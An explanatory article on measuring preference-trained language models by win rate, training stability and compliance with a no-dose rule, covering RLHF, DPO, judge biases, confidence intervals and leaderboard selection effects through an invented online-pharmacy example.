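# Judging a preference-aligned model by win rate, training stability and constraint compliance

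## What the three metrics measure

A preference-aligned model is a language model that developers have trained further to act as a chat assistant, partly using judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers usually describe the result with three measurements. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, either a person or another language model, prefers the new model's answer to that of a fixed older model, the baseline. Training stability is how little performance swings or falls during a training run, and how little it differs between repeated runs. The compliance rate is the share of outputs that satisfy a constraint, which is a rule that applies whether or not anyone likes the result.

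Each metric is measured on a sample, such as a few hundred test questions or a handful of training runs. People who rely on it usually want to know about something much larger, such as every conversation the model will have after release.

### Training on preferences

After training on web text, a base model only continues the text it receives. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base received the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gave the name, then continued with unrelated fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on the same base, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

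The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers train the model on example prompts with good answers, adjusting it token by token to make those answers more probable.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, describe one item of preference data as a prompt, two candidate answers and a label for the better one. Both answers often come from the same model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that these relative judgments are often easier to collect than expertly written answers, which is much of the appeal of training on preferences.

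Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. They usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. In the second stage, the language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

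The reward model only approximates what people prefer. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, note that maximising its score directly tends to make the answers worse. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, normally the SFT model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

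The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over answers the new model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for an answer to the starting model's. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they drift apart. A larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues want this because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and because without the penalty the language model can narrow down to a few high-scoring answers.

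Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same objective with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the stored pairs. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p_new(preferred) / p_start(preferred)) − log(p_new(rejected) / p_start(rejected)) ] )

The symbols p_new and p_start stand for the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model give to an answer, and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Before training, both ratios equal 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the preferred answer four times as likely as it was at the start and the rejected answer half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.595 with β = 0.1. The ratios to the starting model serve as the KL penalty here, and β again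 sets its strength.

Rafailov and colleagues described RLHF as complex and often unstable, and offered DPO as the stable alternative. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning has since slightly outperformed DPO in several comparisons, but still thinks most practitioners should start with DPO because it is much simpler. To finish a model in 2026, developers combine preference training with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for instance, whether a mathematical answer is right. They often go through many rounds of training.

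### Adding a constraint

The worked examples use an invented case, an online pharmacy whose chat assistant answers questions about side effects, storage and delivery. The pharmacy's one firm rule is that the assistant must never state a dose, meaning any amount of a medicine to take or any number of times to take it. The assistant should refer customers who ask for a dose to a pharmacist. The baseline is the current assistant, an SFT model trained on answers that pharmacists wrote. The pharmacy has now trained a successor with DPO, using pairs of answers from which its staff picked the better one.

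Training on preferences alone could easily teach the model to break the rule. For example, a customer might ask how much ibuprofen to take for a headache. One answer gives an amount and the other gives the pharmacist's phone number. Staff who look only for the more helpful answer may well choose the amount, and DPO will then make such answers more likely.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, dealt with this conflict by judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Their labellers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety marks were used to train a cost model, a network that scores how harmful an answer is, above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless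 ones. Reinforcement learning then maximised reward while keeping the average cost, not the cost of each answer, under a limit. To do this, it raised the weight on cost while the average was over the limit and lowered it while the average was under.

The extra safety marks are needed because rankings only show which of two answers is more harmful. If both answers state a dose, the ranking doesn't show whether either is acceptable. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every cost would fit the rankings equally well, and zero would mean nothing. The safety marks fix the zero point. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects to the rankings themselves, because they force the cost model to give one of two harmless answers a higher cost. Its cost model learns from labelled examples instead.

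The other way to add a constraint is a rule check, which can be a short program that takes an answer and returns yes or no. Before training, the pharmacy could run one over its preference pairs and, wherever only one answer states a dose, mark that answer as rejected. A program that looks for a number followed by "mg" would catch "400 mg" but miss "two tablets with breakfast", so the check often needs help from a person or a language model.

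Neither route guarantees that the finished model keeps the rule. DPO widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers, and Lambert notes that it often does so by making both less probable. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to behaviour that the training pairs didn't cover. Chittepu and colleagues address the lack of a guarantee with a test after training. They run the candidate model on held-back prompts and compute an upper bound that its true average cost should rarely exceed. If the bound is above the limit, their procedure returns no model. They hold these prompts back because a model repeatedly adjusted to look safe on one set of prompts may be less safe on others. The bound applies only to the cost model's scores, so if the cost model overlooks a phrase such as "two tablets with breakfast", the bound won't account for it either.

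### Three questions about the successor

The pharmacy has to decide whether to replace the baseline, and it needs to know three different things.

Win rate measures how often people prefer the successor's answers to an opponent's. Zhang and Ranganath prove that any evaluation that respects both the preferences in the data and how often each prompt and answer occurs must be a win rate, up to a rescaling of the probabilities. Under their definition, the result also depends on which prompts are used, which opponent the model is compared against, and whose preferences are collected under what conditions. A successor that beats the pharmacy's own SFT model in most comparisons might lose most of them to a rival's assistant. Zhang and Ranganath also show that a lower DPO loss doesn't necessarily mean a higher win rate, so the pharmacy can't infer the win rate from its training logs.

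The pharmacy also needs to know whether training would reliably give this result again. Two runs on the same data can differ because of the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. Lambert says that the seed can have meaningful effects on the final model and advises running several seeds on the best few settings, partly to find the strongest model. This is sensible for a developer who wants one good model, but the model presented may then be the luckiest of several, and its score may overstate how well the method usually works. The variation between runs matters little if the pharmacy will deploy this one model and leave it unchanged, but if it will retrain every few months as new medicines arrive, it is relying on the method, and the next run may produce a worse model.

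Finally, constraint compliance measures whether the successor follows the rule about doses, regardless of how the baseline behaves. A successor can win most of its comparisons and still state doses, which may be part of why it wins. It can also state fewer doses than the baseline and still state too many.

### The sample and what it stands for

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating test questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The test score is then an estimate of the score over that whole population. The same idea fits all three metrics. For the win rate, the population is every question the pharmacy's customers will ask and every customer who will read the answers. For stability, it is every run the pharmacy's training method could produce, including next year's. For compliance, it is everything the assistant will write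 once it is in use, including replies to customers who are trying hard to make it give a dose.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. They tried out their methods on 22 leading language models. Generalized accuracy has the larger uncertainty because it has to allow for chance in which questions were included in the test. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider universe. People deciding what to deploy nearly always want to know about generalized accuracy.

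The standard deviation, one of two standard tools for describing the uncertainty, measures how far individual scores typically lie from their average. To compute it, we square each score's difference from the average, add up the squares, divide by one less than the number of scores, and take the square root. In an invented example, a pharmacist checks the successor's answers to 100 randomly chosen customer questions for factual accuracy, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and finds 80 correct. The average score is 0.80, so the 80 correct answers each differ from it by 0.2 and the 20 wrong ones by −0.8. The squares of these differences add up to 16, and the standard deviation is the square root of 16/99, or about 0.40.

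An average over 100 questions varies much less than a single score. Its standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, here 0.40/10, or 0.04. A 95% confidence interval, in the form Miller recommends, extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average, which gives 0.80 ± 0.08, or 72% to 88%. Halving the width would take four times as many questions.

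The 95% describes the procedure. If the pharmacy drew 100 fresh questions many times over and computed an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true share of correct answers across all customer questions. Any one interval either contains that share or doesn't. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found that a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty that the interval contains the true value. The review still favours intervals over significance tests because people make fewer mistakes with them.

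Confidence intervals are often wider than readers of benchmark results expect. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating them, warns that a two-point gap between models on a few thousand questions is frequently within the noise. For example, if two models each score around 75% on separate sets of 2,500 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 2.4 points.

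This kind of confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which questions were sampled. It assumes that the pharmacy drew its questions at random from those that customers ask. If staff made up the questions, the interval applies only to invented questions like those. The interval also assumes that the pharmacist's marks are correct.

It also doesn't cover chance variation between training runs. Lambert reports that the team behind Olmo 3, an open family of language models, evaluated each of 14 models three times. The standard deviation of a model's scores averaged 1.24 points on AlpacaEval 3, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, and 0.22 points on MMLU, a knowledge test. Testing the same model more times reduces that noise, but the pharmacy has to train the model again to learn how much the result depends on the training run.

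## Computing a win rate and its margin of error

To compute a win rate, an evaluator gives the same prompts to the new model and the baseline, asks a judge which answer to each prompt is better, and averages the verdicts. Each step involves a choice that can move the result by several points.

### From prompts to verdicts

The pharmacy should draw its prompts at random from real customer messages rather than from public benchmarks, which use other people's prompts. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval 2, which has a fixed set of 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chat model. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which draws on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models.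 Li and colleagues sorted 200,000 prompts from the site into about 4,000 topics. A language model then scored each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity. Li and colleagues took two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics, 500 in all.

This selection makes it easier to tell models apart. Li and colleagues also applied it to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Model rankings based on the 250 prompts they selected had a rank correlation of 0.915 with the rankings from Chatbot Arena's voters, compared with only 0.455 for 250 random WildChat prompts. But the selected prompts don't represent what people usually ask. Arena-Hard consists mostly of technical problems, so a pharmacy whose customers mainly ask about side effects and late parcels would learn little from it.

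The next step is to choose a baseline model to compare against. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo and Arena-Hard uses GPT-4-0314, both OpenAI models from 2023. The pharmacy uses its current assistant. The model being tested and the baseline then answer every prompt, each with the settings it will have in deployment.

The judge sees the prompt and both answers. Language-model judges often favour an answer because of its position. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare answers from three chat models at a time. With the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, swapping the order reversed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of the prompts. GPT-4 Turbo was much more consistent.

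AlpacaEval puts the two answers in random order, so neither model gains from its position over many prompts, but each verdict is noisier. Arena-Hard has the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order, which requires twice as many judgments but cancels the effect of position within each prompt. Xu and colleagues found that judging in both orders gave more coherent preferences than random order when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, but slightly less coherent ones with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

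The benchmarks also record verdicts differently. AlpacaEval uses the probability that the judge assigns to preferring the new model's answer, so a hesitant verdict might count as 0.55. Arena-Hard's judge first writes its own solution, then compares the two answers on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. A heavy loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one, so an Arena-Hard score isn't just a share of wins.

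### Ties and the formula

Suppose the pharmacy draws 800 customer questions and has a language model judge each pair of answers in both orders. (All the pharmacy's numbers are invented.) A question counts as a win if the judge prefers the successor both times, a loss if it prefers the baseline both times, and a tie if the verdicts contradict each other or the judge calls the answers equal. The result is 440 wins, 80 ties and 280 losses.

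win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / prompts = (440 + 40) / 800 = 60%

Counting only the wins gives 440/800, or 55%, and dropping the ties gives 440/720, or 61%. All three rates come from the same verdicts, so a reader who sees only "win rate" can't tell which one the pharmacy used.

The advantage of counting ties as half is that the successor's and the baseline's win rates add up to 100%, and a model compared with itself scores 50%. If only wins counted, two equally good models with 10% ties would each score 45%, and a reader who takes 50% as break-even would think both were losing. Dropping ties keeps break-even at 50% but exaggerates the lead. If 700 of the 800 prompts were ties and the successor won 61 of the other 100, its win rate would still be 61%.

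The number of ties from contradictory verdicts is also worth reporting, because a result near 50% can mean either that the models are equally good or that the judge can't tell them apart. A judge that always picks the first answer contradicts itself on every prompt and gives every model exactly 50%. Letting the judge declare ties doesn't solve this. When Xu and colleagues tried it, the position effect got stronger.

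Some evaluators force a choice instead. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) compared DPO with written instructions distilled from 20 preference pairs. The judge had to pick a winner three times per prompt, with the positions rotated, and the majority decided. But three passes can't be split evenly between two orders, so if the judge always picked the first answer, the model shown first twice would win.

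Krishnan and colleagues also dropped verdicts that their software couldn't read. This removed about 70% of the pairs in one of their seven datasets, which contains psychotherapy responses. The written instructions beat DPO on 71% of the remaining pairs. With the dropped pairs included, the win rate could have been anywhere from about 21% to 91%. They call the psychotherapy results suggestive.

### Why a win rate at all

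An evaluator could score a preference-aligned model in many other ways, such as by its average score from a reward model. Zhang and Ranganath's proof that only a form of win rate is suitable depends on two conditions.

One condition, called preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, where there is one prompt and the model and the baseline each have one fixed answer to it. The score must go up whenever the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer goes up. Without this condition, a model could score well by writing only answers that the judge dislikes.

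The other condition, prevalence-consistency, requires each answer to count in proportion to how often the model produces it. Prompts and the baseline's answers must also be weighted by how often they occur. Suppose the successor answers a question about storing insulin with a clear answer a quarter of the time and a vague one otherwise. The clear answer beats the baseline's with probability 0.9, and the vague one wins with probability 0.3. The successor's score on that question must be the weighted average, 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 45%. An evaluator who generated ten answers and showed the judge only the best would break this condition, unless the pharmacy's customers also get the best of ten.

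Only scores of this form satisfy both conditions:

score = average of h( P(model's answer preferred) )

The score is an average over prompts, the model's answers and the baseline's answers, each weighted by how often it occurs. The function h can be any strictly increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate.

One measure that does not qualify is ranking accuracy, the share of stored preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. The model might almost never write either answer in a stored pair, so ranking accuracy is weak evidence of what users will see. A reward model's average score qualifies only if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

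The choice of h can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model's answers have a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, while another's have a 99% chance on half the prompts and a 20% chance on the other half, an average of 59.5%. The first model has a slightly higher ordinary win rate. But if h is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), the second model scores much higher, at 1.60 against 0.41. Both scores meet the conditions, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

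It also doesn't determine whose preferences should count or which baseline to use. The pharmacy could ask its customers, its pharmacists or a language model. Each choice would give a legitimate win rate, but the results may differ on whether the successor is better.

### The margin of error

The pharmacy's win rate is an average of 800 scores, with 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, so its standard error is calculated like that of any other average. The squared differences from 0.60 add up to 440 × 0.16 + 80 × 0.01 + 280 × 0.36 = 172. Dividing by 799 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.464, and dividing that by the square root of 800 gives a standard error of 0.0164. The 95% interval is 60% ± 3.2 points, or about 57% to 63%. The successor's lead is very unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of prompts.

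The divisor in the margin of error is the number of prompts. The pharmacy has 1,600 verdicts because the judge saw each pair of answers twice. Treating all 1,600 as independent would shrink the margin to about 2.3 points, even though the second verdict on each pair adds no information about how the models handle other questions.

Small leads take far more data. Suppose a new model would win 52% of the time over all possible prompts, and the pharmacy wants to tell this from 50%. Without ties, the standard deviation of a single score is about 0.5, so 2,400 prompts give a margin of 2 points. That sounds like enough, but the measured win rate will land below 52% about half the time, and the interval will then include 50%. To have an 80% chance of an interval that lies wholly above 50%, the true lead has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the interval, plus 0.84 to allow for bad luck):

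n = (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.02)² = 4,900

With 800 prompts, the pharmacy has an 80% chance of detecting a lead of about 5 points, but with 100 prompts the lead would need to be 14 points for the same chance. Krishnan and colleagues used 100 prompts for most of their datasets. On general helpfulness, their written instructions beat DPO 58% of the time, with an interval from 48% to 67%, so either method could be better.

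These calculations assume that each prompt is a separate draw from what customers ask. Often it isn't. Suppose the pharmacy's 800 prompts are really 200 customer questions, each reworded four ways. If the successor explains antibiotic storage well, it will probably win all four versions of that question, and the last three add little. The variance then grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5 the factor is 2.5, the standard error grows by its square root, and the interval widens to about 55% to 65%. If all four versions always gave the same verdict, the pharmacy would really have only 200 prompts.

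The pharmacy can average the four scores for each question and compute the standard error from the 200 averages, without estimating ρ. Statisticians call this clustering, and it also works for several messages from one customer or several questions about one leaflet. It is also correct when prompts are independent, so the pharmacy should cluster whenever it suspects that prompts are related.

Arena-Hard has a mild form of this problem, with two prompts from each topic. Li and colleagues compute their intervals by bootstrapping. They draw at random from their comparisons, allowing repeats, recompute the score, and do this 100 times to see how much it varies. They describe resampling comparisons rather than topics. If scores within a topic had a correlation of 0.2, intervals that ignored it would be about 10% too narrow.

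Readers often use intervals to compare two new models that faced the same baseline. Suppose one scores 60% and the other 55%, each with a margin of 3.2 points. The five-point gap is just outside the margin of error on the difference, which is about 4.5 points, even though the intervals overlap and many people would call the result a draw. The margin is smaller than 6.4 points, the sum of the two margins, because independent errors partly cancel. If both models answered the same prompts, subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt and computing the standard error of those differences usually gives a smaller margin, because some prompts are hard for both models.

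### How the baseline changes the answer

The Bradley–Terry model can predict how the successor would do against an opponent it hasn't faced, because the model's odds of winning multiply along a chain of opponents. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, so the odds of A beating C are their product, 3.5. A should therefore beat C with probability 3.5/4.5, or 0.778.

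Even when the prediction is right, the choice of baseline affects how far apart two models appear. Suppose model X has a 50% win rate against one baseline and model Y has a 60% win rate. Against a much stronger baseline that beats X 95% of the time, Y would win only 7.3% of the time, so the gap would shrink from 10 points to 2.3. The standard error would shrink by only about half, so the evaluator would need several times as many prompts to detect the difference. A baseline about as strong as the models under test is the most informative.

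The prediction fails if preferences are non-transitive, as in rock, paper, scissors. Xu and colleagues tested for this on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. When GPT-4 Turbo compared three models' answers to the same prompt, its preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the models were similar in quality. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the rate was 21% to 23%. Krishnan and colleagues, using a newer judge, found cycles on 13% to 25% of prompts. Deciding each of the three comparisons at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so at the upper end of that range the judge's verdicts were no more consistent than chance.

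Once Xu and colleagues averaged over all prompts, no cycles remained among their 20 models, but the sizes of the win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% against GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. This example alone is weak evidence, because the standard error on that four-point discrepancy would be nearly 3 points if each verdict were a simple win or loss and the three results were independent.

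The baseline's effect on rankings is more troubling. Xu and colleagues ranked the same 20 models 20 times, using a different one as the baseline each time. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout, and an average of 61% kept their rank between any two of the rankings. Some of this must be near-equal models swapping places by chance, and both judge models are now old. Still, a model that came sixth on a leaderboard could easily have come fifth or eighth with another baseline. The researchers recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to all the results, which brought their ranking slightly closer to that of Chatbot Arena's voters.

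The pharmacy has less to worry about because it has only one decision to make and one natural opponent, but it should still avoid chaining results. If last year's test showed the current assistant beating its predecessor 70% of the time, the pharmacy shouldn't announce that the new assistant beats that older model 78% of the time without testing the two against each other.

### Win rates that developers report in 2026

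Papers on preference training still rely heavily on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026), a typical example, reports Arena-Hard results against GPT-4-0314 with 95% intervals. It reports AlpacaEval 2 results both raw and length-controlled, which means adjusted to estimate the result if both answers were equally long. Its Arena-Hard judge is GPT-4.1, a later model than the judges Li and colleagues used.

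Changing the judge can change the ranking of the models. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports retesting an earlier study's released models on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as judge. The ranking differed substantially from earlier reports, and the researchers left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation. Arena-Hard scores from 2024 and 2026 may therefore not be comparable.

A second version of the benchmark has 500 difficult prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Nvidia used all 750 to evaluate its *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) models, again with GPT-4.1 as judge. It left out the optional style adjustment so that its results could be compared with other developers' official numbers.

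That adjustment can change the conclusion. *AERO* (2026) presents a new preference-training method, which had the highest raw win rate on Arena-Hard. After the adjustment for length and formatting, the intervals overlapped too much for the benchmark to clearly separate the new method, a standard method and the model both started from. The starting model even ranked above two of the trained models. The paper kept length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 as its main external test.

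For the most capable models, results often appear as Elo ratings, a scale from chess. Ratings turn results against many different opponents into one number per model, and a difference of d points converts back into a win rate:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with different units. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses it for GDPval-AA, a set of 220 professional tasks adapted from an OpenAI dataset. The firm worked with Anthropic to test Claude Opus 4.6 before launch. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) put the model nearly 150 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which implies a win rate of about 70%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a later version of the test, which implies a win rate of about 44% for Astra.

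Small differences in rating mean very little. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which includes models released up to November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points and Meta's Muse Wonder Full follows with 1,857. The nine-point gap corresponds to a 51.3% win rate for Claude Opus 5.5, but each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the gap is not a good reason to choose one model over the other.

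*RSI Arena* (2026) asked people to vote between chat models, several of them trained by AI systems. In a short final round, Nvidia's own model won 39 of its 65 battles with a model that Astra had trained, and lost 18. Counting the other eight as half a win each gives a win rate of 66%, with an interval from about 55% to 77%. In the arena's main ratings, after an adjustment for style, the two models were level, with the Astra-trained model ahead in only 58% of bootstrap resamples.

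### Reporting the best of many variants

A developer usually trains several candidates. Suppose the pharmacy trains ten variants of the successor, all exactly as good as the current assistant, and tests each on its own set of 800 prompts. Each measured win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the best of the ten will, on average, land about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate of 50%, at 52.7%. The chance that at least one variant will have a 95% interval entirely above 50% is 22%. If the pharmacy reports only that variant, it will claim an improvement that doesn't exist, even though the calculation will look correct.

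Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Chatbot Arena of letting some companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. They also simulated how much this practice could raise a score, but the paper gives two different results. In a summary, ten variants raise the best score by about 100 points, while in the main text, twenty raise it by about 50. On the Elo scale, those gains imply win rates of 64% and 57% against an equally strong opponent.

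They also ran an experiment on the site itself, submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's result depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily. By LMArena's analysis, the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades as new votes arrive. LMArena also pointed out that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping intervals. It said that any developer could test variants, and that helping developers find their best model was a good thing.

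Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. Both are right about the identical copies. The 17-point gap was noise, as LMArena said, but a developer benefits from noise when it can publish the higher of two scores. LMArena is also right that new votes remove the bias, because those votes don't depend on how the developer chose the model. How much bias remains depends on how many of the votes in the published score came in before the choice. If a developer had tested more than ten models at once, LMArena said it would mark the published score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

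Selection also raises results in ordinary research papers. Krishnan and colleagues tried three language models for writing their instructions and reported the best of the three on each dataset, for an average win rate of 75% over DPO. None of the three averaged more than 71% on its own. They acknowledge that someone deploying the method wouldn't know in advance which model to pick, but they estimate that this lowers the win rate by about one point, which is the gap between the three averages. The relevant gap is the four points between 75% and 71%. Some of it may be real, if different models suit different subjects, and some is probably luck.

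The pharmacy can avoid the problem by choosing its best variant on one set of prompts and then measuring that variant's win rate on 800 new ones. It should publish the win rate from the new prompts, along with how many variants it tried.

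## Testing the judge and correcting for its errors

The pharmacy's 60% win rate came from a language-model judge, and the interval of 57% to 63% is calculated as if all the judge's verdicts were correct. But the pharmacy wants to know which answers its customers prefer. If customers disagree with the judge, adding prompts only gives a more precise estimate of how often the judge picks the model's answers.

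Language-model judges often disagree with people. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, including truthfulness and overall quality. They gave the same pairs to twelve language models. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human label 69% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have matched it 66% of the time. Only one person labelled each pair, so some of the disagreement may be human error. Newer judges may also do better.

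Errors that affect both models equally pull the win rate towards 50%. Errors that favour one model are more dangerous because they can make it appear to lead when it doesn't. Researchers have found several causes of such errors, and the pharmacy can test for each of them.

### Answer length

A longer answer is often more complete, so a model trained on human preferences can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. In the comparisons Mikhailov and colleagues collected, people chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and the judges chose it 64.9% of the time. For overall quality, the judges' extra preference for length was negligible when the two answers differed in length by less than a quarter, but it reached 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other.

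More recent judges also favour length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising physicians and then ranked all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places, after controlling for which model wrote it. Physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the longer ones may really have been better.

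To check for this, the pharmacy can group its 800 prompts by how much longer the successor's answer is. Suppose the successor wins 51% of prompts when the two answers are about equally long, and 70% when its answer is at least twice as long. Length, or something that comes with it, would then explain most of the lead.

Dubois and colleagues built an adjustment for length into AlpacaEval. They fit a logistic regression with three terms to the judge's verdicts:

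P(judge prefers the new model) = σ( model term + length term + instruction term )

model term = θ_new − θ_base

length term = φ × tanh( (L_new − L_base) / s )

instruction term = (ψ_new − ψ_base) × γ

The function σ turns the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The model term is the new model's general advantage over the baseline.

In the length term, L_new and L_base are the lengths of the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of the length difference across prompts. The regression estimates φ, which measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. Its value is 0.76 for a difference of one standard deviation and 0.96 for two, and it never exceeds 1.

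In the instruction term, γ measures how difficult the prompt is for the baseline. Each model has its own ψ, which measures how much that difficulty affects it.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero on every prompt and average the probabilities that the other two terms predict:

length-controlled win rate = average of σ( (θ_new − θ_base) + (ψ_new − ψ_base) × γ )

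Suppose the pharmacy's regression gives a model term of 0.10 and a φ of 0.40. Leaving out the instruction term, the successor's predicted chance of winning is σ(0.10 + 0.40 × 0.76), or 60%, when its answer is one standard deviation longer. With the length term set to zero, the chance is σ(0.10), or 52.5%.

The pharmacy can't copy the method exactly. AlpacaEval estimates each prompt's difficulty from the results of more than 120 models. With one new model and 800 prompts, the regression would have 803 unknowns and only 800 results. The pharmacy should drop the instruction term or replace it with a few broad question types.

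The adjustment removes much of the effect of length, but not all of it. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29% as the instructions about length changed.

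A developer could also exploit the adjustment by truncating answers that would lose anyway, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They now penalise large values of φ, which lowers the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

### When length carries information

The regression can't separate the effect of an answer's length on the judge from the effect of what the extra words contain. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges prefer longer answers mostly for their content. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers things like correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer,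 which usually grows with length.

The simplest test pasted three copies of GPT-4's answer together, which tripled the length without adding information. The result won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Long answers full of loosely related detail also lost heavily. The win rate rose when the prompt asked for detailed answers without asking for padding. So the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, wasn't choosing answers on length alone.

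These tests rule out only a crude form of length bias. A judge could dislike obvious repetition and still overrate an answer with two unnecessary but sensible paragraphs. Hu and colleagues measure information by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is. We can't tell from that whether a customer wanted to read the text.

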